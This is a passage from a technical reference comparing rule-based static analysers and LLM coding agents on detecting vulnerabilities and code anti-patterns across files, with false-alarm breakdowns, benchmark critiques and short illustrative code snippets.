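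### Why the warnings were wrong

Li and colleagues sorted the false alarms by cause and illustrated the causes with examples, mostly from the research tools and analysers.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Truncated context | IRIS warned that a value in the message broker ActiveMQ might come from an attacker. Every call that sets the value passes fixed text such as "admins". |
| Misclassified program point | In a Linux sound driver, a language model took a variable named `new` for freshly allocated memory. It is a one-byte number. |
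| Missed guard | RepoAudit reported a null pointer in a Linux driver, but a check earlier on the same path returns an error when the pointer is null. |
| Wrong control flow | A language model combined two versions of a Vim function that never exist in the same program. |
| Departure from the task | IRIS asked its model only about unsafe file paths. The model observed that the code was a database query and flagged it anyway. |
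| Unsupported language feature | INFERROI reported an open database statement that Java closes automatically at the end of the block. |
| Conditions ignored | CodeQL warned that a list lookup in gpac might return null, but the loop around it never goes past the end of the list. |
| Types ignored | Semgrep took an integer parameter named `delete` for the C++ operator that releases memory. |

A misclassified program point is a line that the tool treats as a source or a sink when it is neither. In the four-file example, the tool would make this mistake if it treated an ordinary calculation as a blocking call.

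Claude Code's 103 false alarms break down as follows.

| Cause | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified program point | 43 | 42% |
| Truncated context | 20 | 19% |
| Missed guard | 19 | 18% |
| Wrong control flow | 15 | 15% |
| Other | 6 | 6% |

Truncated context is the cause most closely tied to evidence elsewhere in the code. If Claude Code had avoided all 20 errors from truncated context and changed nothing else, 83 of its remaining 111 warnings would still have been wrong, a false discovery rate of 75% instead of 79%. That probably understates the value of reading more, since some of the 43 misclassifications may also have come from functions whose definitions it never opened. But at least 34 false alarms, those from missed guards and wrong control flow, look mainly like failures to understand code.

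Truncated context caused 35.8% of CodeQL's false alarms, nearly twice Claude Code's share. CodeQL builds a database of the project before it starts, so it rarely lacks access to a file. But its rules follow values only between defined sources and sinks, and they leave out facts outside that route, such as what a function's callers pass in.

The ranking of causes depends heavily on which warnings are sampled. In the earlier version, truncated context caused the most false alarms (136 of 363), followed by misclassified program points (69). In the current version, misclassification caused 3,734 of 5,896 false alarms (63%) and truncated context caused 861 (15%). The team added tools and models and labelled many more warnings. Tools that produce thousands of similar warnings can therefore dominate the total, so the breakdown for a single tool is more useful than the pooled figures.

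Agents also miss guards in other tests. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, 2025) used 879 catalogued vulnerabilities and found that agents that could look up related functions distinguished vulnerable from safe code better than models that couldn't. Both still judged code inconsistently, sometimes misidentifying flaws and sometimes overinterpreting the code that protects against them.

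### The warning about `create_cache`

Claude Code's false alarm about a kernel function that seems to leak memory, which the first section of this reference describes briefly, concerns `create_cache`. The function sets up two caches, which are stores of equally sized memory blocks. A change to the kernel by Senozhatsky gave the function an early return between the two steps. In simplified form, it works like this:

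```c
static int create_cache(pool)
{
    pool->first = make_cache("first");
    if (!pool->first)
        return ERROR;

    name = make_name("second");
    if (!name)
        return ERROR;               // the first cache still exists

    pool->second = make_cache(name);
    if (!pool->second) {
        destroy(pool->first);       // cleans up before returning
        return ERROR;
    }
    return 0;
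}
```

If building the name fails, the function returns while the first cache still exists. Anyone reading only this function would suspect a leak, especially because the next error path does clean up, which suggests that the programmer forgot the earlier case.

The warning is wrong because the caller does the cleanup, but the code could also confuse a human reviewer. A developer might well decide to make the two error paths consistent.

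Li and colleagues count this as truncated context, but the missing evidence was in the same file. `create_cache` is `static`, so in C other files can't call it by name, and its caller has to be in the same file. An older copy of the file in the source browser of OpenBMC, a firmware project, has the matching `destroy_cache` right after it. An agent that read the whole file would have had everything it needed. The label "truncated context" therefore covers evidence a few hundred lines away as well as evidence in a distant module, so the 19% share includes failures that don't span files.

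### Two Vim functions that never meet

In the Vim example from the first section, a language model traced a route through two versions of one function. That example does involve several files. `gui_haiku.cc` defines `gui_mch_destroy_scrollbar` for the Haiku operating system, `gui_w32.c` defines it for Windows, and `window.c` calls it.

The build configuration shows that the route can't exist, because it selects the files for each operating system. The calls in `window.c` look the same whichever files are selected. Reading more source code would not have helped much and may have caused the error, because a model that had seen only one of the two definitions could not have combined them.

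The example almost certainly comes from RepoAudit, the only language-model tool in the earlier version to report anything on Vim. RepoAudit built its call graph by parsing the source without compiling it. This saves developers from building the project first, but it also skips the one step that would have excluded the impossible pair. A conventional compiler-based analyser works on one build at a time, so it can't make this mistake.

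Something similar can happen in a Python project with two modules that share an interface, say one for tests and one for production. If the test version of `database.py` returned stored data and the production version called `requests.get`, an assistant that found the wrong file would misjudge every handler. The setting that chooses between the modules might be in a deployment script.

### RepoAudit's precision in its own paper

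Guo and colleagues report that 40 of RepoAudit's 51 warnings were correct, a precision of 78.43%, on 15 projects averaging 251,000 lines. Li and colleagues later found that two of the 67 RepoAudit warnings they checked were correct. Both figures are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the model doesn't explain the difference.

Part of the answer seems to be how much code RepoAudit examined. It analyses one function per prompt, and Guo's team recorded one prompt and 5,691 input tokens for the kernel's sound directory, which has over a million lines, so it looked at a single function in that run. Li's team ran it on the same directory with its default settings, used almost 24 million input tokens and got 333 warnings. The ten they checked were all wrong.

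A developer searching a million lines of code needs a tool that starts from every possible source, which gives it thousands of opportunities to raise a false alarm. It would have few if it started near a known bug.

Guo's team also scanned nine other projects, ranging from about 15,000 to 1.8 million lines, and reported 185 new bugs at a precision of 85.71%. Developers confirmed or fixed 174 of them, which is better evidence than either team's own labels, since each team judged for itself what counted as a real bug. More than 150 of the bugs came from two projects, libuv and memcached, so the tool may do very well where a project repeats the same mistake many times.

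Whatever the reason, the published precision of a tool is a poor forecast of its precision elsewhere. That applies to Codex's 9.09% as well.

RepoAudit's cost was equally unpredictable. It used 225 million input tokens, costing $1,247.66, on the chat program BitlBee, which has 33,650 lines, but fewer than a million on the kernel's network drivers, which have 3.9 million lines. Guo and colleagues say the cost depends on the number of starting points, which a developer can't easily guess from the size of a project. LLMDFA took up to 4,638 minutes, more than three days, for one project, while CodeQL averaged 21 minutes and Semgrep less than one.

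### Codex as the judge

The current version of the study covers 6,442 warnings, which would have taken about 2,700 hours to label by hand at 25 minutes each. The team therefore built its list of causes from the 355 warnings that people had inspected, had Codex label most of the rest, and checked a sample of Codex's labels. In that sample, 94.36% of the labels were correct.

The 94.36% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because most of the warnings were false. The team counted 5,896 of the 6,442 warnings as false alarms, so a judge that called every warning false would have been right 91.5% of the time on the full set. An error rate of 5.64% across that set would mean about 360 wrong labels, compared with only 546 warnings that Codex and the team accepted as real. The human check sampled from different groups of warnings, so its error rate may not hold exactly for the full set, but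 the estimate suggests that the number of real flaws is less certain than it seems from the accuracy alone.

Codex also judged its own warnings. If it raised a false alarm because it misunderstood a function, it could easily misunderstand the function again when checking the warning. Such errors would make Codex look more accurate than it is, and they would be hard to see in an average over all tools, because Codex's 44 warnings are less than 1% of the total.

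Codex would still have a lower false discovery rate than Claude Code if many of these labels were wrong. If five of the 35 Codex warnings labelled as right were actually wrong, Codex's overall false discovery rate would rise from 20% to 32%. To match Claude Code's 79%, 26 of the 35 would have to be wrong. Codex might also have been too harsh on Claude Code, but it would have had to reject dozens of valid warnings to account for the gap.

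The exact rates are much less certain. Codex was wrong on two of 22 C/C++ warnings, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 3% to 28% for its error rate, and on seven of 22 Java warnings, which gives about 16% to 53%. Nine false alarms are also far too few to show what kind of mistake Codex tends to make, so the breakdown of causes applies only to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Labelling all 44 Codex warnings by hand would have taken under 20 hours and removed the doubt about self-grading.

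## A rule-based scanner and AI agents compared on cross-file vulnerabilities

Snyk Code, a commercial rule-based scanner, did much better on web applications built with common frameworks than CodeQL and Semgrep did in Li and colleagues' tests. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Snyk Code with several AI agents on a benchmark called Snyk VulnBench 2.0. (SAST, or static application security testing, is the security industry's term for static analysis.) All five authors work for Snyk, which sells the scanner.

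Snyk Code found 89 of the 108 vulnerabilities, and Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 found 85. The agent did slightly better on vulnerabilities that span files, and the scanner did better on the rest.

### How Snyk built the benchmark

The benchmark consists of 20 open-source web applications in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, Python and Java, ranging from about 480 to 60,000 lines. Some of the vulnerabilities already existed in deliberately insecure demonstration programs. Snyk's team planted the others using Cursor with OpenAI and Anthropic models, and did not record which were which. The team marked each vulnerability's route from source to sink and confirmed it with a working attack.

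A vulnerability counts as cross-file if that route passes through more than one file, as it does for 62 of the 108. Because the definition covers only the route, a detector may still have to open a second file to check that no guard blocks a "same-file" vulnerability.

To get credit, a tool had to name the correct vulnerability class and locate both the source and the sink to within two lines. For routes with only one or two marked places, locating one was enough. The rule is strict on partial detections, so a report like the one on `show_orders`, which stops before `database.py`, would get no credit.

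The main agent configuration was Claude Code's built-in `/security-review` command with Opus 5 at the "xhigh" effort setting. The team also ran this command with Sonnet 5, and with Opus 5 at medium effort plus access to Snyk's scanner. The other agents were OpenAI's Codex Security, run with three GPT-5.6 models, and DeepSec, a security agent that the team scored separately under a looser rule. No tool received hints about the vulnerabilities.

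### What the scanner and the agent each found

| | Vulnerabilities | Snyk Code | Opus 5 (xhigh) | Only Snyk Code | Only Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same file | 46 | 40 | 32 | 13 | 5 |
| Cross-file | 62 | 49 | 53 | 3 | 7 |
| All | 108 | 89 | 85 | 16 | 12 |

The agent did better than the scanner on cross-file vulnerabilities, but the two disagreed on only ten cases, which split 7 to 3 in the agent's favour. If neither tool were better, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. The overall split of 16 to 12 is even weaker evidence of a difference.

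Each agent also ran only once per application, while Snyk Code gave identical output in three runs. *Antaeus* (2026) ran each tool three times on 35 vulnerabilities, and general agents found a confirmed vulnerability in under 60% of their runs on average. If Opus 5 varies that much, a second run could change both the 16 and the 12.

The classes of vulnerability are more informative than the totals.

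| Class | What an attacker can do | Cases | Snyk Code | Opus 5 (xhigh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the intended folder | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Open redirect | Send visitors from a trusted site to another address | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Prototype pollution | Change properties that JavaScript objects share | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Cross-site scripting | Run code in another visitor's browser | 19 | 13 | 13 |
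| Command injection | Run commands on the server | 13 | 10 | 12 |
| SQL injection | Alter a database query | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server contact an address of their choice | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Mass assignment and insecure direct object reference | Change or read data they have no right to | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Five other classes | Various | 18 | 14 | 13 |

Path traversals and open redirects suit a rule-based scanner because they end at a recognisable operation, such as opening a file or redirecting the browser. The agent did better on access-control cases, which depend on which users may access which objects. A function that saves a profile form looks the same whether or not the visitor should be able to change every field in it, so a detector has to work out what the application is meant to allow. There were only three access-control cases, too few to support a success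 rate.

File boundaries alone did not lower the scanner's detection rate. With cross-site scripting excluded, it found 47 of 55 cross-file vulnerabilities and 29 of 34 same-file ones, about 85% of each. Opus 5 found 49 of the same 55 cross-file vulnerabilities, so its cross-file lead over the scanner shrinks to two.

The tools had the most trouble with cross-site scripting. In five of the seven cross-file examples, data travels from server code into a browser page, for instance from a Go program to a page written with React. Snyk Code found none of these five, and Opus 5 found two.

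The agents also reported at least seven vulnerabilities that were missing from both the answer key and Snyk Code's output, and Snyk's team reproduced all seven in running applications. Four cross the same boundary, from the server to the browser, and six pass through third-party libraries. These findings don't allow a fair comparison between the agents and Snyk Code, because the team reviewed only findings that Snyk Code had not reported.

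### Why Claude Code missed the redirects

Some of the agent's misses came from its instructions. In the version tested, Anthropic's prompt for `/security-review` excludes regular-expression denial of service, in which crafted text makes a pattern search run extremely slowly. It allows reports of open redirects and prototype pollution only when the model is extremely confident.

These three classes account for 20 of the 108 vulnerabilities. Snyk Code found 18 of them and Opus 5 found nine. Tal and colleagues then replaced `/security-review` with a plain request to audit the code for vulnerabilities an attacker could reach. Opus 5 found 16 of the 20, and its results on the other classes barely changed. In the 19 applications this run completed, it found 93 of 105 vulnerabilities, compared with 83 for `/security-review` and 87 for Snyk Code. The plain request also cost about a third less than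 `/security-review`. This was again a single run, about a month after the others.

The results from the configuration with access to Snyk's scanner support the same conclusion. Its agent had to run the scanner once and consider the output, which should have included all 11 open redirects, but it got credit for only one. It seems to have discarded correct warnings because its instructions discouraged them. Overall, it found 80 vulnerabilities, compared with 81 for Opus 5 at the same effort without the scanner.

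### Does the design favour Snyk?

Version 2.0 is fairer than its predecessor, VulnBench JS 1.0, for which Snyk used its own scanner's findings as the answer key. Several features could still help Snyk Code:

- The class names follow Snyk's vocabulary.
- Some of the prompts for planting vulnerabilities included examples from a Snyk database.
- Five of the applications had appeared in Snyk product demonstrations. Without them, Snyk Code leads Opus 5 by 74 to 72 out of 87.
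- Each report could count for only one vulnerability. If one report can cover two, Opus 5 rises to 89 and ties with the scanner.

The comparison could also favor the agents because models from the same families as the agents planted some of the vulnerabilities, and the team's instructions were to keep any that Snyk Code missed.

The two-line rule had little effect on Opus 5 but a large effect on Codex Security. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Security got credit for 34 vulnerabilities, although it had pointed to the right file for 80. It often gave the first line of the function instead of the dangerous call a few lines below, so a developer would probably still find the problem.

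The choice of vulnerability classes probably matters more than any of these. Nearly all the vulnerabilities are routes from a source to a sink, which the scanner is built to follow, and only three depend on permissions. The applications also use well-known frameworks such as Flask, Express and Spring Boot, which a commercial scanner's rules presumably cover.

A rival vendor's ranking shows how much such choices can matter. Hasan, in *We benchmarked 24 SAST tools on ~700 real vulnerabilities*, reports that on 26 Python applications Snyk had a recall of 17%, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had 52%, and a scanner made by Hasan's own company came first with 95%. Each vendor's product came first on its own benchmark, so neither ranking is a reliable guide to how the tools would perform on other code.

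### False alarms, time and cost

Snyk Code produced 425 findings, 336 of which matched nothing in the answer key. Opus 5 produced 114, 29 of which matched nothing. This comparison is unfair to Snyk Code, because most of its unmatched findings were of kinds the benchmark doesn't cover, such as hard-coded passwords. Within the 14 classes the benchmark covers, 31% of Snyk Code's findings and 19% of Opus 5's were unmatched, and some of those may be real vulnerabilities.

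In Li and colleagues' scans, a much higher share of Claude Code's warnings were wrong (about 79%), but those scans covered current projects, where real flaws are rarer.

Snyk Code scanned all 20 applications in eight minutes. Based on the ratios in the paper, Opus 5 took about five and a half hours and cost about $164. The cost of a Snyk licence is not included. Together the two tools found 101 of the 108 vulnerabilities, but a developer would have had to read 539 findings.

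### Small models against Bandit

Yohn, Flancher and colleagues (2026) reported a much worse result for language models in *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?*. They wrote a program called Snitch that ran three open models, gemma3, llama3.1 and qwen2.5, on a gaming laptop. They compared it with Bandit, a free rule-based scanner for Python, on three projects with 224 Python files in total.

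Bandit raised 41 warnings of medium or high severity, four in one project and 37 in another. Even with half credit for partial matches, the best model earned the equivalent of one match in each of those projects. Bandit raised no such warnings in the third project, so recall there is undefined, although the paper lists it as zero.

Snitch's reported locations were wrong more often than not, and some referred to files that don't exist. The prompt asked for a range of line numbers but describes the input only as a filename and its contents, so the models may have had to count lines themselves. They also raised many false alarms. One took Python's constant `calendar.MONDAY` for a secret written into the code. By the paper's results table, false alarms made up between 14% and 89% of the unmatched reports, depending on the model and project. (The discussion gives 49% to 90%, which doesn't fit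 the table.)

The study provides little evidence about cross-file detection, because Snitch sent the model one file at a time and gave it no way to open another. Snitch was therefore not an agent in the sense used here. The study also scored models against Bandit's own output, so no model could have outscored Bandit. For example, when qwen2.5 reported a possible path traversal that Bandit had not flagged, that finding could not raise its recall.

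### Model, harness or task?

Snitch and Claude Code differ in model, harness (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions) and task. Other tests come closer to varying one of these at a time.

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 27 models could name the vulnerable files in projects with real, published vulnerabilities. Each model had the same read-only tools, a limit of 15 commands and a general description of one kind of weakness. The scores are file-level F1, averaged over 500 tasks.

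| System | File F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 0.229 |
| Antares-3B, a small model trained for this task | 0.223 |
| Semgrep | 0.086 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.043 |
| CodeQL | 0.023 |

With the same harness, a strong model beat the rule-based tools, but small general models did worse than Semgrep. Model strength therefore probably explains much of Snitch's failure, although a small model can do well with the right training, as Antares-3B did.

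After developers had fixed the vulnerability, GPT-5.5 still named a file in 72% of the projects, compared with 9% for Semgrep. Some of those reports may have been about other real vulnerabilities of the same kind. Semgrep's 9% is hard to reconcile with its average recall of 0.155, which means that it reported something in at least 15.5% of the unfixed projects. The fixes would have had to eliminate all of its reports in many of those projects.

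The harness also affects recall, and a specialised one isn't always better. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 265 real code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a vulnerability. Using Codex Security instead of ordinary Codex lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the agent more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points but produced more than three times as many findings per change.

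*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the harness could reverse which of two models performed better. On the longest routes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found more vulnerabilities than GLM-5.2 in the OpenHands agent but fewer in Claude Code. The reversal is based on a handful of cases, since DeepSeek found seven of 31 published vulnerabilities (22.58%) in OpenHands and three (9.68%) in Claude Code.

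### Newer models on vulnerabilities that span many files

Yang and colleagues also grouped the vulnerabilities by how many files a reader needs to understand each one. The eight models they tested included Opus 5.5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol, which each found about three-quarters of the vulnerabilities overall. Average recall across all eight was 69.6% when one file was enough and 38.5% when five or more were needed.

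Large changes are harder to review, but recall also dropped among changes of similar size. Among changes touching six or more files, it fell from 59.0% to 38.6%. Yang and colleagues don't break this down by model, so the strongest models may have lost less than the average. Most of the cases that needed five or more files came from V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, where the models did worst overall. Only eight came from outside V8, and recall on them was 51.6%.

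In about two-thirds of the misses, the agent reported a problem in one of the right files but described a different fault. The prompt already included the changed files, so these misses look more like errors of judgement than failures to read the relevant code, although an agent might still not have opened a supporting file.

Priyanshu and colleagues found almost no link between a model's score and the number of files that the fix changed. But that number can differ from the number of files needed to understand the problem, since a simple problem can require changes to ten files and a one-file fix can require reading five. Unlike Tal and colleagues, neither team compared agents with a rule-based scanner on vulnerabilities sorted by the number of files involved.

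## Anti-patterns whose evidence lies in another module

An attack can confirm a vulnerability, but most anti-patterns have no such test. Several 2026 studies still counted detection errors on named anti-patterns. Scores were high when the evidence was in one call or the function around it, and lower when it was in another module, a configuration file or an earlier request. Souza and colleagues found a similar pattern for Shotgun Surgery.

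### A detector that reads one file at a time

SpecDetect4LLM, the rule-based analyser from *LLM Code Smells*, contains no language model, so its errors are a good way to see the effect of missing evidence alone. It checks Python programs for nine smells in the code that calls language models. One is a call that doesn't fix the model version, so an update by the provider can change how the program behaves. Another is a call that leaves the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, at the provider's default.

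Seven people labelled a random sample of files without seeing the tool's output. The table leaves out two smells that were too rare to score.

| Smell | Real cases | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system message (general instructions to the model) | 17 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| No fixed model version | 98 | 84 | 14 | 13 |
| No structured output | 34 | 26 | 8 | 4 |
| Temperature not set | 48 | 33 | 15 | 9 |
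| No limit on time or output length | 32 | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Unprocessed image sent to the model | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Several randomness settings at once | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 238 | 183 | 55 | 31 |

(These counts give a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.77. The abstract has 0.91 and 0.72, which match none of the paper's detailed results.)

The tool was best at detecting missing system messages, the smell with the most local evidence, since a system message is part of the list of messages in the request. Programmers often set time limits in a shared module, and the tool missed 14 of the 32 calls that lacked limits.

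Settings in another module can cause a false alarm. An assistant can also miss an anti-pattern when the project wraps the provider call in its own function, because the line that calls this function doesn't look like a call to a language model.

The team sorted all 86 errors by the information the tool lacked:

- 60 involved data flow between files or the passing of values through variables, dictionaries and wrappers.
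- 14 involved settings that the project makes in another module or at run time.
- 12 involved control flow between functions, for example when the program chooses an object while it runs.

Some of the 60 may not be cross-file errors, because a variable or dictionary can be in the same file as the call. The paper doesn't separate these cases from the rest. The sorting also had no category for badly written rules or wrong labels, so it couldn't have identified errors unrelated to missing evidence.

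### A temperature set in another module

One of the paper's examples of a false alarm looks like this, in simplified form and with different names:

```python
# support.py
from model_client import client

def answer_customer(question):
    return client.chat.completions.create(
        model="gpt-4o-2024-08-06",
        messages=[{"role": "user", "content": question}],
    )

# model_client.py
from openai import OpenAI
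from project_settings import settings

client = OpenAI(
    default_headers={"x-temperature": str(settings.temperature)}
)
```

SpecDetect4LLM reports the smell because the call in `support.py` has no temperature. A detector that followed the import to `model_client.py` would find that the program creates its client with a header, a labelled value sent with every request. The header contains a temperature, whose value is set in a third file, `project_settings.py`. The paper concludes that the project sets the temperature centrally and that the warning is wrong.

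That conclusion is doubtful. OpenAI's API reads the temperature from the request body, not from a header with this name. The header works only if the project sends its requests through a gateway, an intermediate server that converts the header into the real setting. The example doesn't show whether it does. An assistant that followed the import, saw the word `temperature` and dropped the warning could easily be wrong, even though it had read the file that the rule-based tool never opened.

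In a second example, a request handler gets its client from a function that can return either of two clients. One adds a 15-second time limit and a 512-token maximum, and the other adds nothing. An environment variable set at startup decides which client the handler gets, so even an agent that has read the whole repository can't tell whether the calls have limits. The agent's most accurate report would be that the calls have limits unless somebody switches the variable off.

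One shared setting can also cause many false alarms, because every call that relies on it looks incomplete. The team ran the tool on 692 projects and got 28,617 warnings. If its precision on the labelled sample held there, about 4,100 would be wrong. In a project with a central client, an assistant could probably settle many warnings at once by reading the module that defines it.

### CacheLint and the function around the call

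CacheLint, the tool presented in *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), combines rules with a language model but still shows the model only a small piece of code. It looks for mistakes in the use of prompt caching. Providers charge roughly a tenth of the normal price for the beginning of a prompt if a recent request began with exactly the same text. PrivateGPT, a program for asking questions about private documents, put the current time, down to fractions of a second, at the start of its instructions, so no two requests began alike. The developers fixed this by using only the date.

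These mistakes are easy to miss because the program still gives correct answers. Of the 120 that the team collected from ten popular open-source agents, 108 caused no error message.

CacheLint works in three steps:

1. CodeQL, the rule-based analyser from the vulnerability tests, finds the places where the code asks for caching or reads the provider's figures on it.
2. If the question is what a provider supports, the tool compares the code with a table of provider rules, in which each entry has the date when the team last checked it. No language model is involved.
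3. For the other questions, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini receives the place in the code and the function around it. It has to say only whether a guard makes the code safe, such as a line that rounds the time to the day.

On the ten agents, CacheLint found 94 of the 120 mistakes and raised 38 false alarms, a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.71. The team had derived the rules from these same mistakes, so they treat the recall as an upper bound. (The paper states that they scanned the latest version of every project, but the 120 mistakes already had fixes by then. They presumably scanned older versions.)

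All 26 misses involved evidence outside the enclosing function. In 24 of them, a detector would have to compare the prompts of several requests. OpenClaw, for instance, removed old images from a conversation after three turns, which altered text that the provider had already stored. A function that deletes old images looks sensible unless the reader knows that an earlier request contained them. In the other two cases, the changing value came from outside the function that the model saw. Some of the 26 may lie within one file, since the paper distinguishes functions and requests but not files.

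The team then scanned 571 other repositories with CacheLint. Of its 37 reports, 32 were correct, a precision of 0.86. Maintainers confirmed 21 of the 32 and rejected none. Recall is unknown, as in Li and colleagues' scans of current projects.

To find out what each part contributes, Zhang and colleagues replaced the parts one at a time on these repositories.

| Version | Correct reports | False alarms | Precision |
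|---|---|---|---|
| Complete CacheLint | 32 | 5 | 0.86 |
| General question about misuse instead of the question about a guard | 18 | 41 | 0.31 |
| Model's own knowledge instead of the provider table | 17 | 349 | 0.05 |

The second version removed both the precise question and the context that came with it, so the result doesn't separate the two effects. The paper also contradicts itself about the guard question. It reports that the complete tool correctly clears two harmless pieces of code, in the projects unsloth and litellm, but also lists them among the tool's five false alarms. In both, the guard is part of the flagged expression itself. If they really are false alarms, the model had the evidence in its input and still got the answer wrong.

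The third version lacked facts that no repository contains. Depending on the model and the date, code that asks a provider to keep text for an hour was a mistake on Amazon's Bedrock service but correct on Anthropic's own. The team tested gpt-5.4-mini on 33 such facts, and it answered only five confidently and correctly. An assistant would need the provider's current documentation.

Short code fragments may also explain good scores elsewhere. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best method was 93% to 94% accurate at judging whether a static analyser's warnings were right. The paper attributes this partly to most of the warnings involving only short pieces of code, and lists deep or cross-module context among the things models still struggle with.

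### Failures that appear only when the whole project is checked

Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, looked for contradictions between new code and the rest of a project. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, wrote 336 changes for 60 tasks from ten open-source projects, but did not look for faults. The researchers then built graphs of each project's imports, calls, configuration, data formats and so on, and used rules to check the new code against them.

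The rules found 67 failures. Type checkers, which verify that values have the declared kind, found two of them. Tests, two security scanners and a set of text searches found none.

| Kind of failure | Count | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Missing file, return value or data field | 29 | Sometimes within one function |
| Modules that disagree about what they exchange | 18 | Usually two modules |
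| Setting that the project never declares | 12 | The code and the configuration files |
| Package that the project never declares | 3 | The code and the list of dependencies |
| Call to an internal function that doesn't exist in that form | 3 | The call and the module it refers to |
| Name that the project doesn't define | 2 | The import and the module it refers to |

The first group includes functions that should return a value but return nothing on some path, which a reader can see without opening another file. The paper doesn't report how many of the 29 needed evidence from another file, so the total is between about 38 and 67 failures.

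The finding that the usual tools missed 65 of the 67 problems needs careful interpretation. The researchers scored those tools only on problems that their own rules had found, so a type checker could get no credit for catching a failure that the rules missed. The security scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, look for a different kind of fault. The precision of the rules is also less certain than it seems. The researchers checked 20 of the 67 findings individually. For the other 47, they refined the rules until they noticed no more false alarms, which doesn't show how precise the rules would be on new code.

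The usual tools can also catch only part of a problem. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, the Rust compiler made three partial detections, flagging the line that declares a dependency but not the code that uses it. The study's dedicated checker had an advantage because the researchers had given it each project's rules, including the kinds they planted. They see the comparison as evidence that knowing a project's rules is valuable.

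In Mothukuri and Parizi's study, tasks that cut across configuration, request handling and data definitions failed more often, though changes that touched several files failed no more often than changes to one file.

| Type of task | Changes | Failures | Failures per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file | 168 | 27 | 0.16 |
| Several files | 112 | 15 | 0.13 |
| Cross-cutting | 56 | 25 | 0.45 |

(The counts are worked out from the published percentages. The paper describes the last column as the share of changes with a failure, but only 12.5% of all changes had one, which is lower than all three figures.)

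More context did not reliably help the models write consistent code. With only the task description, they produced eight failures in 96 changes. With ten files chosen for their similarity to the task, they produced 24 in 72. The comparison is uneven because 24 of the tasks ran only on GPT-4o and only with the two smallest prompts. The models left settings undeclared six times with the ten similar files, but never when the prompt contained the files that the real change had needed.

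One structural failure the paper describes is a new page that lacks the login check all its neighbours have. The detector for this failure found no cases in the 336 changes or in 43 real projects written largely by AI, probably in part because of its rule. It groups related pages and reports an unprotected one if at least 90% of the group has the same check. The paper gives the minimum group size as four, but a group with one unprotected page needs at least ten pages to reach 90%, so smaller groups can never produce a warning. In the OpenEMR case from Yu and colleagues' benchmark, the neighbouring pages had misleading checks or none, so a majority rule would have failed there too.

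Across the 43 real projects, the rules reported 1,152 failures, 474 of them for packages that the project had not declared or that did not exist. Some of these are probably false alarms. The rule assumes that a Python package has the same name in the code as in the project's list of dependencies, but `import yaml` loads a package listed as PyYAML. A project that correctly declares PyYAML would still get a warning.

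The warnings about settings are weak for a different reason: developers usually keep secret keys out of the repository on purpose and enter them on the server, so a variable that no file declares may still be defined at runtime. In hypertropher-app, a web application with 72 files, seven of the 11 findings concerned four environment variables, including keys for a map service and a database service. No file in the repository declares them, and the paper concludes that they will be undefined at runtime. The rule shows only that the repository doesn't document them, which is a real but smaller problem.

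### SQL anti-patterns visible in a single call

Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on anti-patterns in database code, where a reader can often see the whole problem in one statement. *Detecting SQL Antipatterns in jOOQ Database Access Code Using Large Language Models* (Isberg, 2026), a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, examines Java programs that use jOOQ, a library for writing database queries as chains of Java method calls. The SQL exists only once the program runs, so tools that check SQL text have nothing to check.

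Two of the anti-patterns look like this in made-up code:

```java
// Implicit Columns: fetches every column, needed or not
db.selectFrom(CUSTOMER).fetch();

// Poor Man's Search Engine: searches for text anywhere in a field,
// which an ordinary database index cannot speed up
db.select(CUSTOMER.EMAIL).from(CUSTOMER)
  .where(CUSTOMER.NAME.like("%smith%")).fetch();
```

Isberg compared GPT-5.2, GLM-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and gpt-oss-120B on a dataset of 1,562 labelled occurrences from 61 open-source projects, and chose Opus 4.5 with plain instructions, no worked examples and no extra reasoning. This setup reached an F1 of at least 0.88 when asked to name each anti-pattern and locate every occurrence, which the thesis calls near-optimal. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy and cost much more.

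The anti-patterns in queries were mostly tied to a few jOOQ methods, such as `selectFrom` and `like`. A model that knows the library can recognise the anti-patterns from the call, much as SpecDetect4LLM can recognise a missing system message. A simple search for `selectFrom` would probably also find many of them. The result is good evidence that a model can apply a definition to an unfamiliar way of writing SQL, but it hardly tests whether a model can follow evidence from one module to another.

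The second query would become a cross-file case if its code contained `.like(pattern)` and another class built `pattern`. A detector would then have to find that class to learn whether the pattern begins with `%`. Without a leading `%`, the database can often use an index, and the query may be fine.

The labels also depend on judgement. The thesis measures how consistently an annotator labelled the same code, which doesn't show whether other developers would agree. When Isberg ran the finished tool on 602 projects, it flagged 15,931 occurrences and found Implicit Columns in 89% of the projects. Many of the projects' developers may have used `selectFrom` deliberately, for example on a table with only three columns.

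### Energy smells found function by function

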